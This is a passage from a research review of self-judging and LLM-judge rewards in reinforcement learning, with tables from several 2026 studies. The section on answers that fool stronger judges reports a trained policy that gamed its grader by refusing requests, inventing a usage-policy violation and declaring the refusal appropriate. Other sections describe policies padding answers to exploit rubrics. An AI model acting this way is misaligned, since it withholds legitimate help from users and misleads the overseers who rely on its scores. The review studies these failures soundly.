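| HealthBench-Hard | 28.2% | 30.1% | 40.3 points | 38.4 points |
| ResearchQA | 50.4% | 57.4% | 37.2 points | 29.5 points |

The peak scores changed much less, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Dropout works less well when criteria overlap, because if two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the gold scores by a further 0.8 and 1.5 points, but large gaps remained. Yang and colleagues didn't train a policy with Claude as the judge, so we can't tell from their results how dropout compares with a stronger judge.

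### When the rubric is wrong

A strong judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. In that case the bias comes from the difference between the rubric and true quality, so more accurate grading doesn't remove it.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

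The rubrics largely explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving out unwanted content. A longer answer can satisfy more of the criteria for inclusion, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. The number of false claims per answer also rose.

The judges' instructions may partly explain the size of the 78.4% preference. The prompt without the rubric told judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but the training rubrics gave it little weight.

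The HealthBench curves need the same caution, because HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics. While the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was improving on HealthBench, its overall rating from judges without the rubric fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. Ratings still fell less with the better training judge. On test prompts from the training domains, the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

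### Answers that fool the stronger judge

Strong judges also have weaknesses that a policy can find. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. Policies trained with the judges that scored immediately soon received rising scores from the training judge but falling scores from the gold judge, even when the training judge had 14 billion parameters.

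Trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters, a Llama 3.1 8B policy earned very high scores from the gold judge. But it earned them by refusing the request, claiming that the request broke a usage policy it had invented, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of a benchmark's creative-writing prompts.

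GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where the exploitation rate stayed low. The two studies used different tasks, and Mahmoud and colleagues' judge checked specific criteria, while the gold judge here gave a single overall score. Training also ran for up to 1,200 steps here, compared with fewer than 500 in the medical runs. A low exploitation rate over a few hundred steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist exploitation in longer training.

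The usual accuracy test did not reveal the difference between the smaller reasoning and immediate judges. After fine-tuning, both kinds agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers. Other models wrote those answers, so the test could not show how the judges would score the invented refusals that the policy later learned to write.

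## Experiments that change only the judge

A direct comparison of self-judging with a stronger external judge would train the same policy with the same prompts and algorithm, changing only the judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* came close to this in 2023. It used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as judges, and their agreement with people's preferences between summaries rose with size, from 62.7% to 73.8% to 78.0%. The policy was a model of the smallest size. Its summaries beat the SFT model's in 71% of human comparisons after training with the largest judge's preferences and in 68% after training with the smallest judge's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

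A 15-point lead in accuracy therefore made little difference to the policy. But the smallest judge wasn't a true self-judge. It was fine-tuned differently from the policy, it compared summaries from other models, and its preferences were used to train a separate reward model, which then scored the policy. Several experiments from 2026 avoid some of these complications, mostly by having the judge score the policy's answers directly against a rubric.

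### A frozen copy and three external judges

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with four judges: a frozen copy of itself, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B. This is the clearest available comparison between a true self-judge and larger external ones. The two policies in URPO's comparison, by contrast, also trained on different data.

The judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric, and replies "True" or "False". Ordinary GRPO would then treat every token in the answer alike. Grad2Reward gives more of the reward to the tokens that influenced the verdict. If $e_t$ is the vector that represents token $t$ inside the judge, $c$ is the criterion and $z$ is the verdict, then

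$$b_t = e_t^\top \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y, c), \qquad r_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}\; r(x,y)$$

Here $b_t$ estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the reward concentrates on a few tokens. GRPO then computes each token's advantage from its own reward and the rewards of later tokens.

The tests use 500 questions each from HealthBench, RaR-Medicine, ResearchQA and RaR-Science. The last column shows the average of the four scores.

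| Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Frozen copy of the policy | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

The self-judge raised the average by about 10 points and the largest judge by about 11. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is hard to know whether this difference is real. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs with the same small policy and the same four benchmarks, with standard deviations mostly below two points. This is only a rough guide because the grader was different, but the largest gap between judges in any column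 above is only 2.2 points, so the results don't support any ranking of the four judges.

The test grader was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, from the same family as the largest judge. The shared family could have favoured the policy trained with that judge, so it can't explain why the self-judge did nearly as well. A lenient grader would be a bigger problem, because it could hide differences between the policies. Mahmoud and colleagues had found Qwen3-30B-A3B lenient when grading medical answers from another Qwen2.5 policy.

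Grad2Reward was also an unusually favorable test of the matching view. The method uses the judge's internal gradients to distribute the reward, so a copy of the policy might pick out the right tokens better than an unrelated network would. Yet Llama, which has a different lineage, did equally well on average. The results don't clearly support the accuracy view either, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues didn't measure how accurately each judge applied the rubrics, and the larger judges may not have been much better at it.

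They attribute the improvement under self-judging to the policy's own potential rather than to outside knowledge. But the rubrics came with the datasets (ResearchQA's, for example, come from published survey articles), so the judge only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion that someone else had chosen.

A higher rubric score doesn't guarantee a sound answer, either. In an example the paper presents as accurate, the trained policy advises a traveller on malaria drugs. It writes that chloroquine doesn't work against one of the two main malaria parasites, then writes that the drug works against most strains.

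### Larger judges, similar policies

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of judge sizes. The EvoLM method uses Qwen3-8B both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question. A separate frozen judge scores the answers against the rubric. Training switches between improving the answers and improving the rubrics every 50 steps.

To train the rubric writer without human labels, EvoLM pairs a current answer $a^+$ with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, $a^-$, and assumes that the newer one is better. The reward for a rubric is

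$$0.7\,\big[J(a^+) - J(a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F$$

where $J$ is the judge's score under that rubric and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives the newer answer 0.8 and the older one 0.5, a valid rubric earns 0.51. The judge therefore affects both the reward for answers and the kind of rubric that the model learns to write.

Judging accuracy in the table is measured on RewardBench 2, with the judge using the trained rubrics. The policy's overall score averages twelve benchmarks, and the last two columns split that average into coding and everything else.

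| Qwen3 judge | Judging accuracy | Policy, all 12 | Two coding benchmarks | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1 | 67.9 | 74.0 | 66.7 |
| 1.7B | 46.0 | 69.3 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| 4B | 61.6 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| 8B | 59.5 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| 14B | 67.6 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| 32B | 66.5 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 67.9 |

Judging accuracy mostly rises with the judge's size, but the 1.7B judge produced the best policy. Li and colleagues conclude that the rubric's content matters more than the judge's ability. They suggest that larger judges may handle vague criteria better, which would give rubric writers less reason to be precise.

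One of their other results fits this explanation. The 8B judge's accuracy was 62.4% with rubrics from the writer trained with the 1.7B judge and 59.5% with rubrics from the writer trained with the 8B judge. Training with the weaker judge may therefore have produced slightly more usable rubrics. However, Li and colleagues didn't check whether rubrics became vaguer as the judge grew. They also didn't train policies with one fixed rubric writer and several judges, which would have separated the judge's two roles.

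The policy scores fit the explanation less well. If larger judges weakened the rubrics, the 14B judge shouldn't have nearly tied with the 1.7B judge while the 4B judge came last. Most of the variation comes from the two coding benchmarks. On the other ten, all six policies are within 1.2 points of one another, and the 32B judge's policy is slightly ahead. Even with the same 1.7B judge, one of the two coding scores ranged from 71.9 to 88.8 as Li and colleagues changed the rubric writer's prompt and reward.

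The 0.6B judge was less accurate than choosing one of four answers at random (25%), yet the policy trained with it scored higher than those trained with the 4B, 8B and 32B judges. The comparison doesn't include the untrained Qwen3-8B, so the twelve benchmarks may not have been very sensitive to this training. The experiment is weak evidence that small judges are better, but it shows that much higher judging accuracy brought no clear benefit here.

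The 8B judge is in effect a frozen self-judge, since the policy also started as Qwen3-8B. The policy trained with it did better than the one trained with the 4B judge and worse than the other four, so matching the judge to the policy gave no visible advantage. But the policy wrote its own rubrics in every run, so even the runs with a 32B judge were partly self-judged.

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of sensitivity with a larger policy, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. They fixed the rubrics before training, using answers from stronger teacher models, and changed only the judge that applied them. ArenaHard tests difficult requests and creative writing, and PLawBench tests Chinese legal reasoning.

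| Judge | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Sonnet also graded these tests, but the policy trained with Sonnet as the judge did no better than the others. During training, Sonnet tended to reward longer answers, and more of that policy's test answers hit the length limit.

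These judges may have been about equally strong at this task. On 100 rubric judgments checked by people, Qwen3-235B was right 83% of the time and Sonnet 81%, so the accuracy view would predict similar results from these two judges. They erred in opposite directions, with Qwen3-235B wrongly crediting 16 criteria and wrongly rejecting one, and Sonnet wrongly crediting one and wrongly rejecting 18. The human check didn't include Qwen3-32B, and none of the three judges was the policy itself.

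### How the judge is asked

Changing the judging prompt can matter as much as changing the judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Under the standard prompt, the judge explains its reasoning and then decides whether an answer meets one criterion. Under the other prompts, the judge decides before explaining, gives no explanation, gives a score from 0 to 10, or sees the whole rubric at once. The figures below are averages of the four test scores, in percent.

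| Judging prompt | 1.5B policy, Qwen judge | 1.5B policy, GPT-OSS judge | 1.7B policy, Qwen judge | 1.7B policy, GPT-OSS judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then verdict | 27.0 | 28.9 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| Verdict only | 28.6 | 28.5 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| Verdict, then explanation | 29.7 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
| All criteria at once | 25.5 | 28.1 | 40.3 | 41.6 |

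With the 1.5B policy, the larger judge was 2.6 points better when the prompt presented all the criteria at once, but about one point worse when the verdict came before the explanation. Testing only one prompt could therefore have favored either judge. The larger judge may also have had an advantage in testing because the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was from the same model family.

Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it to the wrong verdict. Putting the verdict first prevents this. The order may also explain part of the benefit of scoring from 0 to 10, since the 0-to-10 prompt lists the score before the explanation, while the standard prompt lists it after.

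The accuracy of judgments, measured against three stronger models, did not consistently predict which ones led to better policies. Scores from 0 to 10 usually led to better policies than true-or-false verdicts, but they made GPT-OSS-20B's judgments less accurate in all four settings.

Another possible factor was how often the judge gave every answer in a group the same reward, since GRPO can't learn from such a group. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the 1.7B policy's medical answers, 38.8% of groups had uniform rewards if it gave only verdicts, compared with 6.2% if it wrote an explanation first. However, the resulting policies scored nearly the same on the two medical benchmarks.

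Of the judge's properties, robustness to a change in strictness best tracked the policy results. Zhang, Li and colleagues judged each answer under a strict, a neutral and a permissive instruction about how much evidence a criterion requires. A robust judge gives the same verdict under all three. In each of their three comparisons (verdicts or scores, where the explanation goes, and judging one criterion at a time or all at once), the option that usually trained better policies was also usually more robust.

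That is only three comparisons, and the measure favours scores over true-or-false verdicts. Changing a score from 7 to 6 reduces robustness by 0.1, while changing a verdict from true to false reduces it by 1. A judge that gives scores could therefore look more robust only because its output can change by a smaller amount.

The paper also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same model as its judge, which is true self-judging. It didn't train that policy with any external judge, so the result doesn't show whether an external judge would have been better.

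### Rewards and labels from trained scorers

An external reward model can be very accurate on a benchmark and still train a poor policy by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues replaced both the rubric and the judge with Skywork's second-generation reward model, which scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2. The resulting policy averaged 59.7, almost ten points below EvoLM's best.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also had trouble with this reward model. The policy's answers became so long that its score on ArenaHard's hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty restored that score to 71.4, but the creative-writing score still fell, from 51.6 to 42.3. Both results are consistent with a policy exploiting what its reward model overrates. These figures come from an earlier grader and aren't comparable with those in the table above.

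A Skywork reward model did much better as a source of labels for DPO. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight sources of preference labels for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its own judge, RightDiff, first lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting usually count as immaterial. The judge then turns the material differences into a rubric and uses it to choose the better answer.

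The table shows the sources for which the paper reports judging accuracy, along with Skywork. Accuracy is the average on two benchmarks of answer pairs, and both policy scores are win rates.

| Source of labels | Judging accuracy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM | 79.1 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| RubricRM | 76.3 | 52.9 | 41.3 |
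| Skywork | not reported | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| RightDiff 4B | 79.5 | 53.8 | 41.6 |
| RightDiff 8B | 81.1 | 56.4 | 42.5 |

The two versions of RightDiff make the fairest comparison, because they share a training method and data. The larger one was 1.6 points more accurate, and its labels produced a slightly better policy on both tests. Accuracy is less informative when comparing different kinds of labeller. ArmoRM was more accurate than RubricRM, but its labels produced a worse policy. Accuracy was measured on other models' answers, so RubricRM may still have been the better judge of this policy's answers. RubricRM is also built on Qwen3 and ArmoRM on Llama 3, so the result doesn't rule out some benefit from using a judge more closely related to the policy.

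DPO may have suited Skywork better because it uses only the ranking of two answers, which gives the policy less opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes. The policies and tests also differed, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison. None of the eight label sources was the policy itself.

### When a rubric makes judging easy

Rubrics are probably a large part of why judge strength made so little difference in these experiments. Zhang, Feng and colleagues distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them from criteria that require the judge to supply it. In the question about the coat, "states that the final price is 75 euros" contains the answer, while "gives the correct final price" requires the judge to work it out.

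Suppose a self-judge believes that the 25% cut and the 25% rise cancel out. It would accept the wrong answer, 80 euros, if it were asked whether an answer gives the correct price. If it were asked whether an answer gives 75 euros, it would only have to look for that number, so its misconception would do no harm. A stronger judge would be right in both cases, so it has an advantage only with the vaguer criterion.

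If the criterion gives the wrong answer, 80 euros, both judges will reward it. EvoLM faces this risk because the policy writes its own rubrics. For one question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, its trained rubric gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer was 144. That answer is correct, and even a small judge can check whether a response gives it. If the rubric writer had made an arithmetic mistake, a stronger judge would only have applied the mistake more reliably.

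*QUBRIC* provides some evidence that self-contained criteria narrow the differences between judges. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had four judges apply criteria that were self-contained and criteria that were not. They measured each judge's agreement with Claude Sonnet 4 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.72 for the self-contained criteria and 0.61 for the others. All four judges had a higher kappa on the self-contained criteria, but the 0.61 average is based on only 59 criteria.

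Judges can differ more when an answer is unfinished. Zhang, Li and colleagues used judges to guide a policy as it wrote, scoring partial answers and keeping the most promising ones, without changing the policy's weights. Final answers scored 2.6 to 10 points higher with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge than with GPT-OSS-20B, across all 12 comparisons. Both judges had the rubric, but they had to predict whether a partial answer would eventually meet it, which depends more on the judge's own ability than scoring a finished answer does.

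A rubric doesn't make a weak judge safe in longer training. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with the weaker judge declined only after about 200 steps. *QUBRIC* trained for only 60 steps on instruction following, so its results may have been similar across three judges because the judges' different errors had not yet had much effect.

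## How self-judging reinforces its own errors

Unless its rubric contains the right answer, a self-judge relies on the same knowledge as the policy, so it tends to go wrong on the same questions. It is therefore likely to approve wrong answers that the policy gives with high confidence, and training then makes those answers more common.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

A judge's average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer. The policy is right 90% of the time on the half of the questions that are familiar, and only 10% of the time on the other half, where it has learned a misconception. In both halves, two sampled answers include one right and one wrong 18% of the time.

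Judge R errs at random and picks the right answer from 60% of these mixed pairs. Judge C shares the policy's misconceptions. It picks the right answer every time on familiar questions but only 20% of the time on the others, so its average accuracy is also 60%.

An answer's reward here is the probability that the judge picks it, and $\lambda = 1/\beta$ again measures how strongly training favors higher-reward answers. If the judge's accuracy on a kind of question is $a$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{\lambda(2a-1)}$. The table shows how often the resulting policy is right.

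| $\lambda$ | Judge R: familiar | Judge R: misconception | Judge R: all | Judge C: familiar | Judge C: misconception | Judge C: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 92% | 12% | 52% | 96% | 6% | 51% |
| 5 | 96% | 23% | 60% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 45% | 72% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 86% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At the start, both judges improve the policy at the same rate. Random errors then average out, and judge R slowly corrects the misconceptions. Judge C instead makes the policy certain to give the answers it already favored, including the wrong ones. Judge C's accuracy also falls, from 60% to about 30% at $\lambda = 5$, although the judge hasn't changed. By then the policy rarely errs on familiar questions, so most of the remaining mixed pairs come from questions the judge usually gets wrong.

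Preference training can reinforce a policy's errors when the judge tends to make the same ones. This correlation is probably highest when one model both generates and judges the responses, though a self-judge can sometimes catch its own mistakes and an external judge can share the policy's misconceptions.

### The self-confirming loop

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this correlation mainly in policies that reward themselves by majority vote. The policy answers a question several times, the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. In a softer version, each answer's reward is the share of samples that gave it. Both are extreme forms of self-judging because the reward depends only on the policy's own answers.

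The study uses three measures of error. For a group of $G$ answers, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the correct reward, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy's own votes would give. Then

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac1G\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac1G\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|, \qquad \rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

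The first metric measures the size of the errors, and the second measures how closely the reward matches the policy's own judgment. In the third, FN is the reward wrongly withheld, FP is the reward wrongly given, and $p$ is the share of right answers. If errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers, FN/FP would equal $p/(1-p)$, so a negative value means the errors lean towards over-rewarding.

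Of eight answers to the question about the coat, five give 80 euros, two correctly give 75 and one gives 60. Majority voting wrongly rewards the five and withholds reward from the two correct ones, so the noise is 7/8, or 0.875. The softer rule reduces it to 0.59. The coupling is 1 in both cases. The skew makes more sense over several questions. On a second question, seven of the eight answers are right and majority voting makes no errors. Across both questions, nine of the 16 answers are right, so if errors were random, the ratio of wrongly unrewarded to wrongly rewarded answers would be 9/7. The actual ratio is 2/5, which gives a skew of about −0.89, a strong lean towards over-rewarding.

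To separate the effects of different kinds of reward error, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems. They started with correct rewards and added errors of a chosen kind. As they added more noise, the model learned more slowly and reached a lower final accuracy, until training collapsed. They plot this transition but don't give a single error rate at which it happens. In theory, flipping half of the rewards at random leaves no useful signal.

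At equal noise levels, errors that depended on the policy's predictions did substantially more harm than independent errors, as in the example of judges R and C. Closer coupling to those predictions helped when the policy's majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

### Over-rewarding and under-rewarding

At a fixed level of noise, final accuracy was also lower when more of the errors were over-rewards, where a wrong answer is rewarded. Withholding reward from a right answer weakens the training signal towards it, but rewarding a wrong answer trains the model towards that answer and counteracts the remaining correct rewards.

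A further experiment took ordinary majority voting and used the true answers to correct some of its rewards:

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the over-rewards helped as much as correcting every under-reward. The comparison isn't quite fair because majority voting produces more over-rewards than under-rewards. It errs only when the most common answer is wrong, and in those cases at least as many samples give that answer as give the right one.

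The two corrections also leave very different training signals. In the coat example, correcting the over-rewards leaves all eight answers with zero reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from that question and trains only on questions where the majority is right. Correcting the under-rewards leaves seven answers with full reward, although five of them are wrong. The fixed-noise experiment is therefore better evidence that an over-reward is worse than an under-reward.

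In uncorrected runs, reward noise grew during training and shifted towards over-rewarding. A prompted self-judge tracked the policy less closely overall, but could still track it closely on wrong answers.

The policy also stopped finding some correct answers that it could find before training. Before training, at least one of 16 samples was right on 89.2% of the arithmetic problems. Majority voting reduced this share to 60.2% and the prompted self-judge reduced it to 70.6%, even though both raised average accuracy. Training on correct rewards raised the share to 95.5%. When the policy no longer produces the right answer to a problem, the judge has no right answer to reward and cannot correct the policy.

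### Using several copies as the judge

The remedy in the study, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), loosens the link between one policy and its reward:

1. Several copies of the starting model answer each question, and RLER pools their votes.
2. The reward mixes the majority rule with the softer one, leaning towards the majority when the copies are confident.
3. RLER keeps fewer samples of the majority answer when the copies are unsure of it.
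4. Each copy trains on different questions, so the copies' errors become less alike. At the end, RLER merges their weights into one model.

RLER used four copies for the arithmetic problems and two for the other tests. The figures are average accuracies in percent, and the last column shows the results of training on correct rewards.

| Starting model and test | Start | Prompted self-judge | Majority vote | RLER | Correct rewards |
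|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, arithmetic | 41.5 | 48.3 | 57.4 | 71.5 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, arithmetic | 30.7 | 41.7 | 48.4 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | 25.7 | 13.4 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same six | 13.5 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, general knowledge | 48.7 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 56.4 |

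Both policies did worse on the harder mathematics tests after training with the prompted self-judge than before it. RLER scored highest in every comparison among the methods that didn't use correct answers, and most of its advantage came from pooling votes. With Qwen on arithmetic, RLER beat a single policy's vote by 14 points, while a plain majority vote over four copies scored 67.6 and beat it by ten.

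The copies all came from the same checkpoint, so errors can become less correlated without a judge from another family. But the benefit was limited. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the pooled vote was more accurate than the average copy by 0.5 points at the start, 4.9 points 40% of the way through, and 2.1 points at the end. A judge with different pretraining might have kept the errors more independent, but Tan and colleagues didn't test one.

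### Measuring self-preference

Besides sharing the misconceptions in an answer, a self-judge may rate the answer too highly because it is its own. How often a judge picks its own answers over another model's can't show this bias, since a good model should win often. Researchers therefore focus on cases where the judge's own answer is no better than the other model's.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, look at criteria that an answer objectively fails. They compare how often a judge $J$ wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models:

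$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

Here $O(J,G)$ is the share of model $G$'s failures that judge $J$ marks as passes. The ratio is 1.5 for a judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models', and 1 for a judge that is equally lenient with both.

The researchers tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check. On IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but few were clearly above 1 given the uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a unit test for a program, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 still judged about 97% of the tests correctly, and a ratio can be large even when both error rates are small.

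A strong model's failures may simply be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. In the two hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio stayed at 13.7 and 14.7, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 1.1 and 2.0, neither clearly different from 1. So difficulty seems to explain much of the effect for GPT-OSS-120B but little of it for GPT-5.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a judge pairs of answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of ten, and two answers count as equal if their average scores are within 0.25 points. The paper measures bias as how often a judge picks its own answer from these pairs, minus a baseline from comparisons that don't involve its answers. Across 20 models, more capable judges were often no less biased, and some were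 more biased. The 0.25-point threshold is tight for such a noisy scale, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average.

### Self-preference or uncertainty

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the reported bias toward a model's own answers comes from hard questions. A model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to judge the answers, and will then sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance.

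Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer $o_J$ with a wrong answer $o_K$ from another model to the same question. With $s_J(o, o_R)$ as the probability that the judge prefers answer $o$ to the better reference answer $o_R$, self-preference is

$$\Delta s_J = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

When four earlier experiments were repeated with this control, using 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have reported. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some larger models still had a sizeable bias, including 19 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B on the knowledge test MMLU.

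This is compatible with the results on objective criteria, since both studies still find a real preference in some strong models. The control by Roytburg and colleagues is stricter because it holds the question fixed, while Pombal and colleagues matched only the general level of difficulty.

Whether a judge prefers a wrong answer because it wrote it or because it can't tell that it's wrong matters less for training than for a leaderboard. On MMLU questions that Qwen2.5 32B had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer a 67.6% chance of beating a right one, and another model's wrong answer a 50.5% chance. Without self-preference, it would therefore still have judged these questions no better than chance. A model can sometimes judge a question it failed to answer, though. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers about a 35% chance, whether or not it had written them.

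### When every answer comes from the same policy

The experiments above compare answers from different models. In self-judging, the policy normally writes all the candidates, so a bonus it gives its own work usually cancels in DPO and GRPO, as does a bonus for answers from a particular model family.

Pass-or-fail marks are an exception, because self-preference can turn every failure in a group into a pass and leave the policy nothing to learn from. Self-preference also matters whenever the answers come from different sources. If a developer pairs the policy's answers with human ones, for instance, the judge may favour the policy's answer even when the human one is better.

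When all the answers come from one policy, self-preference can still bias the judge towards those that look more like its own work. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference tracked the length of an answer more closely than its probability under the judge. Length varies from sample to sample, so a self-judge could turn self-preference into a preference for long answers. The misconceptions from the first example also remain, because they lead the judge to favour one candidate over another regardless of who wrote them. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they didn't train a policy to test this.

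### A live self-judge alongside software tests

Self-judging can help despite these errors if something else decides what counts as success. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained software agents whose attempts to fix a bug earn 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. When all eight attempts fail, the tests don't show which came closest. Their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR), has the current policy compare failed attempts in pairs and pick the one that made more progress towards the real fault. BSR turns these choices into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15.

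A failed attempt can therefore never get a higher reward than a successful one. BSR's update rule adds a further safeguard by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts without dividing by the standard deviation. Two failed attempts with rewards of 0.15 and −0.15 get advantages of 0.3 and −0.3, while a success and a failure get 1 and −1. GRPO's normalisation would have given both pairs advantages of 1 and −1, so the judge's scores would have counted as much as the test results.

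On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the results were:

| Policy and training steps | Tests only | Tests and BSR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

Random bonuses of the same size gave the 14B policy 30.9% after 270 steps, so the judge's choices carried information. The gain for the 32B policy is small enough to be noise.

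Every ten steps, Wu and colleagues had Kimi K2.5, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, repeat 200 of the policy's comparisons. They measured agreement with macro F1, which is about 0.5 for random choices between two options and 1 for complete agreement. The F1 score was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. The 14B policy nevertheless kept improving on SWE-bench Verified. Its score on a second benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, fell from 8.67% to 8.11% between steps 270 and 400, but the score of the policy trained on tests alone also fell and stayed lower.

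A self-judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful in this role, because the tests limit the damage from its mistakes. The judge also had outside help from a correct fix for each bug, which the policy did not see while working. The result is good evidence that a policy can refine an outside reward, but little evidence about whether it can supply the whole reward itself.

### Comparing evidence instead of asking for a verdict

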